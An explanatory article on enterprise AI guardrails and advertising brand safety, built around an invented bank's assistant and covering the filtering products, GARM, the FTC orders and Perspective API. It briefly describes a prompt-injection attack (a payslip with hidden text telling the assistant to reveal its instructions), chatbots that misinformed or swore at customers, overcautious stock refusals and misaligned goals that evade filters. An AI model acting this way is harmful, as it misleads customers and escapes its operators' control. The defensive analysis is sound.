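# Enterprise AI guardrail products and the market for brand-safe generative AI

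## What a guardrail product is and who pays for it

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block, rewrite or flag them. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which generates text in reply to text. Firms that let customers interact with such a model buy guardrails, or build them from free components, partly to prevent harm and partly to keep the model from embarrassing the firm. The second aim is called brand safety, a term from advertising, where it means keeping a company's adverts away from content that could damage its reputation.

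Guardrails vary a good deal in their components. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual ones: banned phrases, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) trained to recognise harmful content, a second language model that evaluates the first one's answers and, where a model can run code or operate other software, a monitor that checks each action and halts the program if necessary.

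The example from here on is an invented bank whose customer-service assistant handles one million exchanges a month. An exchange is one customer message plus the answer to it. Each month, 1,000 exchanges (0.1%) break the bank's policy, and the other 999,000 are ordinary questions about cards, fees and mortgages.

### One exchange, from message to answer

Suppose a customer asks whether to put her savings into gold. The bank does not want its assistant to give investment advice.

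Her message reaches the guardrail before it reaches the model. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, checks the message against all of the bank's rules in parallel to save time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If a rule matches, the service discards the call to the model and sends back a fallback message that the bank wrote in advance.

AWS calls this kind of rule a denied topic. It consists of a title, a definition of at most 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives almost the same example, a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. AWS also tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition, which rules out "investment advice, apart from questions about our own savings accounts".

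Besides blocking a message, an input check can pass it on unchanged, rewrite it, or only log it. Nearly all messages should pass unchanged. If the customer types in her card number, the check can replace the digits with a placeholder before the model receives them. The toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA can also rephrase a message, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the service reports what it finds but takes no action, so the bank can see how a new rule performs before letting it block anyone.

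If the bank has turned on AWS's logging of model calls, blocked content appears in the logs as plain text, according to a note in AWS's *Create your guardrail*. A log file may therefore contain the very card number that led the filter to block a message.

Another customer asks what happens if he misses a mortgage payment. His message passes, and the model drafts an answer, perhaps after looking up the bank's own documents. More checks can run at this stage. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes checks on retrieved documents, the course of the conversation and calls to other software. Microsoft's cloud service can scan what an agent (a model that acts through other programs) is about to send to a tool, and what the tool returns. Checks on tool use matter far more for an assistant that can move money than for one that only answers questions.

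The output check then examines the draft and, again, can let it through, mask part of it, record it or replace it with the fallback message. One start-up, ZeroDrift, sells only an output check. *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (Gillin, 2026) gives the example of a message that promises a guaranteed investment return. Depending on the policy, the service can supply replacement text, recommend blocking the message or send it to a human reviewer. It records the original message, the rule, the action and the result. ZeroDrift charges one cent per check, which would come to $10,000 a month for the bank's million answers.

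The bill also depends on which check blocks the exchange. With AWS, if the input check stops a message, the bank pays only for that check. If the output check stops an answer, the bank pays for both checks and for generating the answer.

The customer sees the fallback message, usually some version of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, lists this stock refusal among the drawbacks of filtering because users may find it unhelpful and, in high-risk situations, it can itself do harm. For example, a bank customer who writes that she is on the phone with a fraudster right now may get this refusal because her message mentions fraud.

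### Guardrails and refusal training

Refusals can also come from the model itself. In refusal training, developers adjust a model's internal parameters until it declines certain requests. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged and checks its text from outside. OpenAI does both. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training models to respond safely and then adding layers that check inputs and outputs.

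For the bank, the main difference is control. It rents its model and had no say in what the developer trained it to refuse, and nobody trained it to avoid praising a rival's mortgages. With a guardrail, the bank can add that rule itself and remove it a week later if it works badly. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one external filter, gives the drawbacks as extra false refusals and extra computation. The false refusals add to the model's own, so some legitimate customer questions that one layer allows will be blocked by the other.

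Firms also write instructions that the model receives with every conversation, such as "never swear" or "do not discuss politics". These instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them, and they are distinct from both training and guardrails.

Guardrail products come in three forms:

- An open classifier is a downloadable model that labels text as allowed or disallowed, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy in the developer's own words together with the text to judge.
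- A cloud service, such as Bedrock Guardrails, runs the checks on the provider's machines, beside the model that the firm already rents there.
- A guardrail toolkit is software with which a developer writes rules and chains several checks around a model, such as NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails, whose sample uses include keeping a model off politics and holding it to a particular style of language.

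### What firms ask to have filtered

The requests fall into four groups. The last column lists the relevant filters for each group from AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

| Group | At the bank | AWS filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A customer in debt threatens violence against a branch manager and asks for help planning it | Content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct |
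| Damage to the brand | The assistant recommends a rival's mortgage, takes sides in an election, answers rudely or promises to waive a fee that the bank will not waive | Denied topics, word filters, checks of an answer against source documents |
| Leaks of data | One customer's address appears in another customer's chat | Filters that detect personal data and block or mask it |
| Attacks on the system | A customer uploads a payslip with invisible text that orders the assistant to reveal its instructions | Prompt-attack filter |

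The payslip is an example of prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document or message makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The same AWS filter also checks for jailbreaks, which are requests users word to get a model past its restrictions.

Brand filters, unlike other guardrails, mainly protect the seller. If the assistant mentions that a competitor's mortgage is cheaper, the customer is unharmed and probably better off, but the seller risks its reputation and sales. Filters on promises also protect customers, who can lose money by relying on a false one. But a firm would want to filter rival products, politics and tone even if no customer ever suffered from them.

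A denied topic works the same way whether it describes bomb-making or a competitor's savings account, and AWS files its example about investment advice under "harmful content". A word filter for competitors' names is even cruder. It matches exact words, so a customer who misspells the rival bank's name will get past it.

### How to measure a filter

A classifier typically gives a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter blocks content. A lower threshold makes the filter block more of the content it should, but also more acceptable content.

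Three measures describe the result. Recall is the share of violating messages that the filter catches. If it stops 900 of the bank's 1,000 violating exchanges, its recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the filter wrongly flags, out of 999,000 at the bank. Precision is the share of flagged messages that violate the policy, and an employee who reviews the flags would notice it first. Because acceptable exchanges outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, even a very low false positive rate can leave precision low.

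AWS and Microsoft label their filter settings in opposite ways. At AWS, a filter strength of "high" blocks the most content, including content that the classifier has only low confidence is a violation. At Microsoft, the setting is the lowest severity that the filter will flag, so "low" flags the most content and "high" flags only the most severe. Microsoft's own table labels the low setting "least restrictive", which contradicts the description beside it. A bank that copied its settings from one provider to the other would get roughly the opposite of what it wanted.

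A guard can enforce some policies without error, but not all. Amer and colleagues study when a guard can block every text that breaks a policy and pass every text that doesn't. For a model that could produce any text at all, they prove that such a guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets that condition. Policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when somebody runs it, in general do not, and when they don't, every guard errs on infinitely many texts.

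The theorem does not set a minimum error rate for guardrails in ordinary use, and an imperfect filter can still be a good one. Amer and colleagues conclude that a firm should write down the error rate it will tolerate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of attacker, which seems right to buyers who copy other firms as well as to careful ones. They also point out that a monitor can enforce some limits on actions exactly. The bank can guarantee that its assistant never makes a transfer above £500, provided the monitor checks every transfer and can stop it, but it cannot guarantee in the same way that the assistant never misleads anyone.

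### Who pays, and why

The firm that deploys the model pays for the guardrail product, but it is harder to establish which department pays. Analysts address security teams as the buyers. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a commentary from autumn 2025, advises chief information security officers to work with developers, data scientists, innovation teams and compliance officers.

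Security chiefs do not always lead AI security, though. In a vendor's survey in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*, chief information officers led it at 29% of firms, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and security chiefs at 14.5%. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 28% of respondents said the board or executives bear ultimate responsibility for AI, 18% named the head of information or technology, 13% named the security chief, and 20% did not know. These figures only hint at whose budget pays for a filter, because the person who leads AI security or answers for AI may not be the one who pays.

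Legal and compliance departments are natural customers for a product like ZeroDrift's, which turns written company policies into rules and uses a model the firm trained on attorney-labelled data. Product teams probably pay when the guardrail is added to the cloud bill for an assistant they already run. Marketing departments have the most obvious interest in brand filters, but there is little evidence that they pay for them.

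Two cases from early 2024 supply much of the motive for buying guardrails. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, because its website chatbot had wrongly indicated that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

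The other case only embarrassed the company. In January 2024, the parcel firm DPD's chatbot swore when a customer asked it to and wrote him a poem about its own uselessness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI element.

A University of Sydney (2026) commentary was still citing the DPD and Air Canada cases as precedents in March 2026, after an assistant at the supermarket chain Woolworths misbehaved. Preventing the two failures would take different products. DPD's chatbot swore despite an instruction not to, and a profanity filter would have caught it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a polite, on-topic answer that was wrong, and only a comparison with the airline's own page on bereavement travel would have exposed the error. That chatbot may not have been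 a language model, since *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether it used AI. The ruling is good evidence that a firm is responsible for its chatbot, but it shows little about how language models fail.

Guardrails do not address misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and many AI researchers worry about this more. A guardrail checks texts and actions against a firm's policy, and a model with the wrong goals could produce a month of answers that break no rule. Some people think guardrails compete with research on detecting and preventing misalignment, because both are called AI safety and may draw on the same budgets and specialists, so a company that has paid for filters can feel it has done its share. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* makes a related complaint, that developers favour narrow fixes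 such as content filtering which leave the way they build models largely unchanged, although the neglected harms it discusses come from uses such as the military and policing rather than from misalignment.

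## Brand safety in advertising, 2017 to 2026

Before companies worried about what their chatbots might say, they worried about which web pages and videos their adverts appeared beside. They agreed on lists of content to avoid and paid software firms to recognise it, but often could not check how well the software worked. Firms that buy brand filters for language models have much the same problem.

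### How advertisers lost control of the page

A company that buys a page in a newspaper knows roughly what else the newspaper will print. Automated buying, which the industry calls programmatic advertising, took that knowledge away. When someone opens a web page, an auction decides, usually within milliseconds, whose advert she sees. Buyers set their conditions beforehand: the kinds of publisher they want, the audience, the type of device, the location and the price they will pay, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against the advertising agency Havas. (The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, is an American competition regulator.)

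Suppose the invented bank wants to advertise mortgages to people in their thirties who live in large cities. The software finds such a person and bids to show her an ad on whatever page she is reading. The page may belong to a property website or be one the bank would be ashamed to appear on. The bank could negotiate with each publisher directly, but this is slower and costs both sides more.

In 2017 major advertisers boycotted YouTube after discovering that their adverts had run alongside terrorism-related content on the site. *From brand safety to suitability* (Rachel Griffin, 2023) describes the controls that followed. YouTube began automatically analysing every video eligible to earn advertising money. If a video fails, YouTube can demonetise it, which leaves it online but without adverts or advertising income for its creator. Moderators can also demonetise a video that users have reported,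 instead of deleting it.

YouTube then sorted the remaining videos into three inventory tiers called "limited", "standard" and "expanded". Advertisers that choose "limited" appear only beside the tamest videos, while those that choose "expanded" accept nearly everything YouTube has not demonetised. Meta and TikTok later copied the design.

Advertisers can add their own keyword blocklists, which keep their adverts off any page containing certain words. These lists are cheap but crude. A bank that blocks "debt" also keeps its adverts off articles about paying off student loans, whose readers it would like to reach. In 2018 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, advised advertisers not to block entire keywords or categories.

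Advertisers can also hire a verification firm, the best known being DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). These firms classify pages before the auction so that the buying software can avoid bidding on unsuitable ones. After the auction, they monitor where the adverts went and can block some from appearing.

### GARM's floor and its three tiers

All these tools need a taxonomy, a list of content categories with definitions. A group within the American advertising agencies' trade association published one in September 2018. In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), whose members were advertisers, agencies and platforms. GARM adapted the agencies' list into an international standard.

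GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* first appeared in September 2020 with eleven categories, including terrorism, online piracy, hate speech and "debated sensitive social issue". GARM began work on a twelfth, misinformation, in June 2021 and added it in June 2022.

Each category has a floor, below which content is unfit for any advert. Above it, the framework divides content into high, medium and low risk, and each advertiser decides how much risk to accept. The industry calls the floor brand safety and the choice above it brand suitability. The FTC's example of suitability is an airline that keeps its adverts away from news of a plane crash, while a clothing company might not mind advertising beside the same story.

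The category for arms and ammunition works as follows. The definitions are GARM's, shortened, and the examples are invented.

| Level | GARM's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Promoting sales of illegal arms, explaining how to obtain, make or use them, or glamorising them as a way to harm others | Instructions for building an illegal machine gun |
| High risk | Glamorising illegal sale or possession, or showing harmful uses of illegal arms | A man shows off his collection of stolen pistols |
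| Medium risk | Dramatic use of weapons in entertainment, breaking news and opinion pieces about arms | A film trailer with a shoot-out, or today's report on a gun-control vote |
| Low risk | Educational, informative or scientific treatment, and news features | A museum's film about how muskets worked |

The framework's risk levels cover the same subject and differ only in how the content treats it. A classifier that enforces the framework therefore has to distinguish among content that celebrates a subject, reports on it, or teaches about it, which keywords cannot do. Some of the distinctions are odd. For example, breaking news about guns is medium risk while a feature article about guns is low risk, so a cautious advertiser will avoid a newspaper's breaking news about guns but advertise beside its features about them.

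The wording is also careless in places. The floor forbids promoting "Sales of illegal arms, rifles, and handguns", and it is unclear whether "illegal" applies to the rifles and handguns. A licensed gun shop's promotional video is unfit for any advert if it does not, and seems to fit nowhere in the framework if it does.

GARM used nearly the same phrases for most categories, changing only the subject. It forgot to do so at least once, so the high-risk entry for spam describes a "gratuitous depiction of Online Piracy". Griffin concluded from the repetition that GARM had not thought through many of the categories individually. People who sort training examples by these definitions have to guess what GARM meant, and a classifier trained on those examples will reproduce their guesses.

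### Customised settings and uniform rules

Griffin studied the published policies of Meta, YouTube and TikTok, along with earlier research, and identified four ways advertisers' concern for their brands affects what everyone else sees.

Advertisers' standards affect users most directly through platforms' rules on what they may post at all. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, many large advertisers boycotted Facebook to make it improve its hate-speech policy, and major platforms soon agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the WFA's. Meta has since told advertisers that Facebook's content rules match or exceed GARM's floor in every category. If that is right, Facebook bans everything the industry considers unfit to carry adverts, even in posts that would never have carried one.

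Demonetisation rules reduce what creators can earn from videos that remain online. When Griffin wrote, YouTube demonetised all discussion of terrorism and of "sensitive current events like war, death, or tragedy", even for advertisers that had chosen the expanded inventory. Meta said only what "may" affect earnings, so creators had to guess and were probably cautious as a result.

Optional advertiser settings, such as the three tiers, can have a similar effect if most advertisers choose the same one. Finally, platforms may recommend advertiser-friendly content more often, or design their sites to encourage it. The evidence for this is the weakest of the four. YouTube denied that demonetisation affects recommendations. One YouTuber found a close correlation between the two for his own videos, but Griffin accepts that there is no conclusive proof.

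By 2023 the industry preferred the term "suitability" to "safety" because it implied that each brand could choose its own settings. Griffin argues that the result was closer to a single set of rules. Most platforms put advertisers in the middle tier by default, and she expects that most advertisers never change it. The middle tiers are similar across platforms because the platforms draw on GARM's framework. Meta and TikTok also hired the same firm to sort their content, Zefr, which built a set of examples of GARM's categories for training other classifiers. A video that one platform classifies as unsuitable is therefore likely to be classified the same way on the others.

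Griffin's account of the incentives is persuasive, although she did not measure how many advertisers keep the default settings or how often the platforms agree about the same video. Her most worrying example is GARM's definition of high-risk social content, which includes discussion of debated social issues in a "negative or partisan context". Much ordinary political argument meets that description, and the default settings exclude it.

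The evidence is better for gay and lesbian creators. An independent 2019 investigation cited by Griffin found that YouTube demonetised videos with words such as "gay" in their labelling, but kept adverts on otherwise identical videos with those words changed. This direct comparison is much stronger evidence than creators' complaints would be. Some creators responded by leaving such words out of their tags, which made their videos harder to find.

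YouTube had apologised in 2017 for some earlier cases, including a video of a lesbian wedding and one of a boy coming out to his grandmother, and treated them as technical errors. A group of creators sued in California in 2019 and lost, because American law lets platforms moderate almost as they like. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give reasons for demonetising a video and to hear appeals. Griffin doubts that the Act covers adverts withheld because of an advertiser's own settings.

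Advertisers have little reason to complain about such mistakes. When a filter wrongly excludes a video, the loss falls mainly on the creator, because the advertiser has many other videos to choose from and loses almost nothing. A wrong refusal by the bank's assistant harms the bank more, because the person refused is its own customer. The bank should therefore want a lower false positive rate for the assistant than it would tolerate in its advertising. It may not get one if it keeps the product's default settings, as Griffin expects most advertisers to do.

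### What the verification firms' classifiers did

DoubleVerify and IAS both advertise their use of AI. IAS has claimed to be 42% more accurate than the next best provider at classifying online content, and to process over 280 billion digital interactions a day.

The research firm Adalytics began investigating brand safety products after a multinational company asked it to review where its adverts had run. The company's agency, buying platform and verification firm had all said that its campaigns were 100% brand safe, but the company found its adverts on pages with obscene titles. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reports the results of its search for more such cases, with observations up to July 2024.

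Several marketers from large brands picked out pages they considered unsafe. Their list had about 40 pages on Fandom, a site where fans write encyclopaedias about games and films. The pages covered subjects such as sex acts, rape, decapitation and racial slurs. Adalytics then recorded which adverts appeared on these pages and read the adverts' code, some of which contained encoded references to a charge for brand safety. For example, IKEA adverts appeared on a page whose title called for the lynching of black people, and their code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's service.

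The adverts alone do not prove that a classifier failed, because an advertiser may have bought the service and chosen very permissive settings, as one marketer pointed out to Adalytics. Adalytics saw adverts for hundreds of major brands on such pages and doubted that bad settings could explain them all.

The ratings IAS sent to publishers are harder to explain away. On many sites, IAS's server rates the page in seven categories before the auction. Adalytics took these to be adult content, alcohol, downloads, drugs, hate speech, offensive language and violence. The server returned "very low" in all seven for a page whose title was a racial slur in decorative letters, which might fool a simple program. It returned the same ratings for a page whose title was an obscene insult in plain letters.

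IAS also rated harmless pages as risky. It rated a CNN article about a new space capsule "high" for adult content and an article about pumpkin spice lattes "medium" for alcohol. A Reuters report on an antitrust lawsuit against Apple got "medium" for hate speech. The front page of the Washington Post got at least one "medium" rating for violence in ten of the twelve months from April 2023 to March 2024.

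Not all of these ratings are mistakes. A newspaper's front page often reports violence, so that rating may have been accurate, and any fault may lie in a policy that penalises news. The marketers also objected to some Fandom pages that were encyclopaedia articles on psychology or history, although GARM's framework counts educational treatment of sex as low risk. But treating a latte as alcoholic or a racial slur as harmless is wrong under any reasonable policy.

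Adalytics chose pages easy to find and made no claim about how common the errors were, so its results don't establish recall or a false positive rate. Even a very good classifier will produce some absurd ratings across billions of pages. IAS did rate at least one sexual page "high" for adult content. The ratings publishers receive may also differ from those IAS applies for advertisers.

The more serious finding for anyone buying a filter is that customers could not work out the error rates themselves. Several told Adalytics that their verification firms reported results by website and not by page, so they could not see which pages had carried their adverts or how the software had classified those pages. Both firms held a "Brand Safety Certified" seal from an industry body, but this was little help. The body required its members to use a recognised list of categories such as GARM's and to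 keep adverts away from content below the floor. The bank would do well to insist that its guardrail supplier provide a log of each exchange and verdict, and to have someone read a sample.

### The end of the common standard

On 6 August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X sued GARM, the WFA and several advertisers, alleging that an illegal boycott had cost it billions of dollars. Two days later, GARM announced that it would shut down because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

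The lawsuit failed, at least at first. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed it on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown any harm of the kind antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). X had lost advertising revenue. The company, then called Twitter, reported $1.076 billion in advertising revenue in its last quarter as a public company in 2022, and X's present owner, SpaceX, reported $367 million for the second quarter of 2026. But Boyle held that X's allegations, even if true, would not amount to an antitrust claim (MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*).

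X appealed, then settled with the WFA on 29 July 2026, and the WFA (2026) promised not to restart GARM or anything similar. X's appeal against the individual advertisers continues with the US Justice Department's support, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*.

The FTC pursued the advertising agencies instead. Six of them (WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Omnicom, IPG and Havas) handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that American advertisers spent through agencies in 2023. Omnicom and IPG accepted an order in September 2025 as part of a settlement that allowed them to merge. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu followed on 15 April 2026, and Havas on 30 June. The court has approved the orders with these four agencies.

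The FTC argues that agencies should compete on brand safety as they do on price. An agency with a more accurate filter could offer its clients the same protection with more readers and cheaper advertising space. The FTC alleges that the agencies avoided this competition by agreeing on one floor, and that their clients lost the better tools competition would have produced. It also alleges that the misinformation category cut off money to conservative publishers and so damaged public debate.

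Much of the FTC's evidence comes from the agencies' own statements. A vice president of their trade association said in 2018 that on safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". In 2021 the head of GARM suggested adding "willfully misleading" content to the definition of misinformation, and cited the conservative website Breitbart as an example of why. The published definition includes those words but also requires a direct connection to harm.

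The case that advertisers were harmed is less clear. The FTC acknowledges that each advertiser still chose its own tier above the common floor. It also says that Publicis planned a brand safety guidebook in 2019 because WPP had published one, and that Publicis wanted to keep its version for clients. The FTC cites this to show that agencies could compete on brand safety, but it equally suggests that some of them still did. The FTC alleges that conservative publishers' advertising sales fell sharply around the time GARM adopted the new category, but the timing alone cannot show that the category caused the fall.

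No court has ruled on these allegations. WPP "neither admits nor denies" them (the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC*, 2026), and UPI reported that Publicis and Dentsu did not admit wrongdoing either. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability and which the FTC criticises at length, has sued the FTC over the Omnicom order. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said that NewsGuard does not work with the three agencies that settled in April (MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards*). That may be true now, but the FTC quotes a 2022 message in which Publicis recommended NewsGuard for avoiding misinformation sites.

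The order with WPP is narrower than the FTC's announcements, which present the orders as a ban on common brand safety standards. It bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to limit business with a publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary. It also bars WPP from steering clients' money based on political viewpoint (including judgements about what counts as misinformation), journalistic standards or commitment to diversity. Those clauses do not appear to stop agencies from sharing a definition of pornography or malware. A client may still give WPP its own list of publishers to avoid for political reasons, but WPP may not offer that list to anyone else. The order applies only in the United States and lasts ten years.

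Griffin and the FTC have very different politics and worry about different victims, but both object that a few large companies' idea of acceptable content became the general standard. They disagree about the cause. If the agencies' agreement produced the uniformity, as the FTC contends, the orders should reduce it. On Griffin's account, platforms would have converged anyway, because they court the same advertisers, copy each other's controls and hire the same classification firms. The orders don't bind those platforms or firms. GARM's original eleven categories also survive in a taxonomy from the Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical arm, so classifiers can keep applying them without GARM. Griffin's explanation therefore seems more likely to predict what advertisers will get in the next few years.

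### Adverts beside a chatbot's answers

Verification firms traditionally rate pages before adverts appear on them, which is difficult in a chatbot because the model writes each answer when the user asks. For example, a bank might pay to advertise loans in another company's chatbot, where a user asks how to hide his debts from his wife. The chatbot's operator would have to classify the conversation as it happens or send the text to a verification firm to classify.

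Outsiders would also find it harder to check the result. Adalytics could open a Fandom page and see what everyone else saw, but it has no access to strangers' conversations, so the bank would depend on the operator's records even more than advertisers depended on those of the verification firms.

GARM's distinctions would carry over fairly well to chatbots. A request for help building an illegal gun would fall below the floor, and a question about the history of muskets would be low risk. An operator could then use one classifier to decide both whether to show an answer and whether to sell an advert beside it. The threshold for withholding an advert needs to be lower than the one for withholding an answer. A chatbot should answer a frightened user who asks about cancer symptoms, but a bank would probably not want its loans advertised underneath.

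## From comment moderation to guardrail toolkits, 2017 to 2023

Newspapers worry about the comments under their articles, much as advertisers worry about the pages their adverts appear on. In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released the best-known software for judging such comments. Companies that build language models later used it on their models' training data and answers. OpenAI then built a classifier for its own customers, and by 2023 developers could download guardrail toolkits.

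### Perspective's toxicity score

Jigsaw's Perspective API is a free service that other software can call over the internet. A newspaper's website, for example, can send it a reader's comment, and Perspective returns a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. People rated example comments, and Jigsaw trained a model to predict their ratings.

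*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, points out that the raters used a looser definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published. They could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, whereas Jigsaw's definition requires both. Raters could therefore label a rude comment toxic even if it kept people in the discussion.

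Publishers still liked the service, which was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day.

A website can't use the score directly as the probability that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, and few real collections have that proportion. Suppose that, in such a set, nine in ten comments with a score of 0.9 are toxic. At the invented bank, only one exchange in 1,000 breaks the policy. If "toxic" and "against the policy" meant the same thing, and the bank's messages otherwise resembled Jigsaw's comments, the odds that a message scoring 0.9 breaks the policy would be 9 × 1/999, or 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%.

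A website therefore has to find its own threshold by testing. Many researchers simply picked one, such as 0.7, and often did not report it.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, so a threshold that worked one year might not work the next. Hartmann and colleagues cite a team that rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity test, although none of those models had changed.

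Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw left out of its documentation. If a customer sent a bank a long, polite complaint that ended with a threat, the score would not reflect the threat.

### Harmless sentences with high scores

Jigsaw's early tests showed that its model scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" had appeared in the training data largely as an insult, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce it.

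A similar problem affects dialects. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared phrases in African American English with equivalents in general American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two mean the same thing and speakers of the dialect do not find the second offensive.

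A few chosen phrases can't show how large the problem is in ordinary use, so Sap and colleagues also measured the correlation between Perspective's scores and signs that a tweet was in the dialect. The correlation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.31 and 0.45 in two collections of tweets that other researchers had assembled to study abuse. Among random tweets, it was only 0.06 with the dialect and 0.04 with authors who described themselves as African American. The average bias in an ordinary stream of messages may therefore be small, but people who use the affected phrases, perhaps every day, may experience much more of it.

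The raters probably contributed. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to paid workers, who rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the workers were told the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The tweets also came from other collections, not Jigsaw's training data. Still, Perspective's raters judged comments without knowing who had written them, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

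Hartmann and colleagues argue that nobody outside Jigsaw will ever be able to determine whether the bias came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments, because the company did not document who the raters were.

Perspective missed abuse as well. In one test it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A bank with customers in several countries would need to test each language separately, because a filter could do well on average and still hardly work in one language.

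### Perspective moves into language models, then shuts down

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective, a free tool that scores text for toxicity, to evaluate their language models' output and to reduce harmful training data, according to Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

Using Perspective both to filter training data and to test the finished model compounds its errors. If a developer removes every training text that Perspective scores as toxic, much harmless writing by gay people and speakers of African American English is also removed, and the model learns less about how they write. If the developer then tests the model with Perspective, it scores better for avoiding such language. Hartmann and colleagues make this argument, which is convincing about the direction of the error, but they did not measure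 its size.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for the Perspective API, which still works as of October 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no help with moving to another. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, operators of online communities discuss using general language models instead.

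Researchers lose more than publishers do, because after December they can't repeat any measurement they made with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers of new classifiers can at least compare their results with those scores.

### How OpenAI built its moderation endpoint

Perspective's makers designed it for reader comments, but OpenAI needed to check the far more varied text that customers sent to its models, along with the models' replies. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation endpoint, the address at which software can reach the service. Brand safety was one purpose of the service from the beginning. The paper gives two reasons for wanting such a classifier: a model's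 provider wants to know that the model follows its policies, and customers may want control over content to handle sensitive uses or reduce "brand risk".

OpenAI's taxonomy has five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI divided some of them by severity and described what they exclude, such as sex education or quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it. GARM's framework for advertisers similarly distinguishes between promoting a subject and discussing it.

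The classifier gives eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving children, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Customers can set a different threshold for each score. A school might choose a low threshold for sexual content, while a publisher of crime novels might choose a high one for violence.

Raters need precise instructions to apply such a taxonomy consistently. OpenAI held regular meetings about borderline cases and texts on which raters and auditors disagreed, then added the results to the instructions. It also found that auditing random samples of the raters' work was nearly useless. At the bank, a rater who marked every exchange as acceptable would be right 99.9% of the time. In each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that raters had labelled as violations, to find false alarms, and ten that the model rated as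 probable violations, to find ones the raters had missed.

OpenAI checked its existing labels for errors by splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half. Each model then scored the other half. Auditors examined a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, raters relabelled all the texts where the two differed.

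The hardest problem was finding violations to train on. In a random sample of real traffic, raters marked only 3.4% of texts as violations of any kind and 0.03% as hateful threats.

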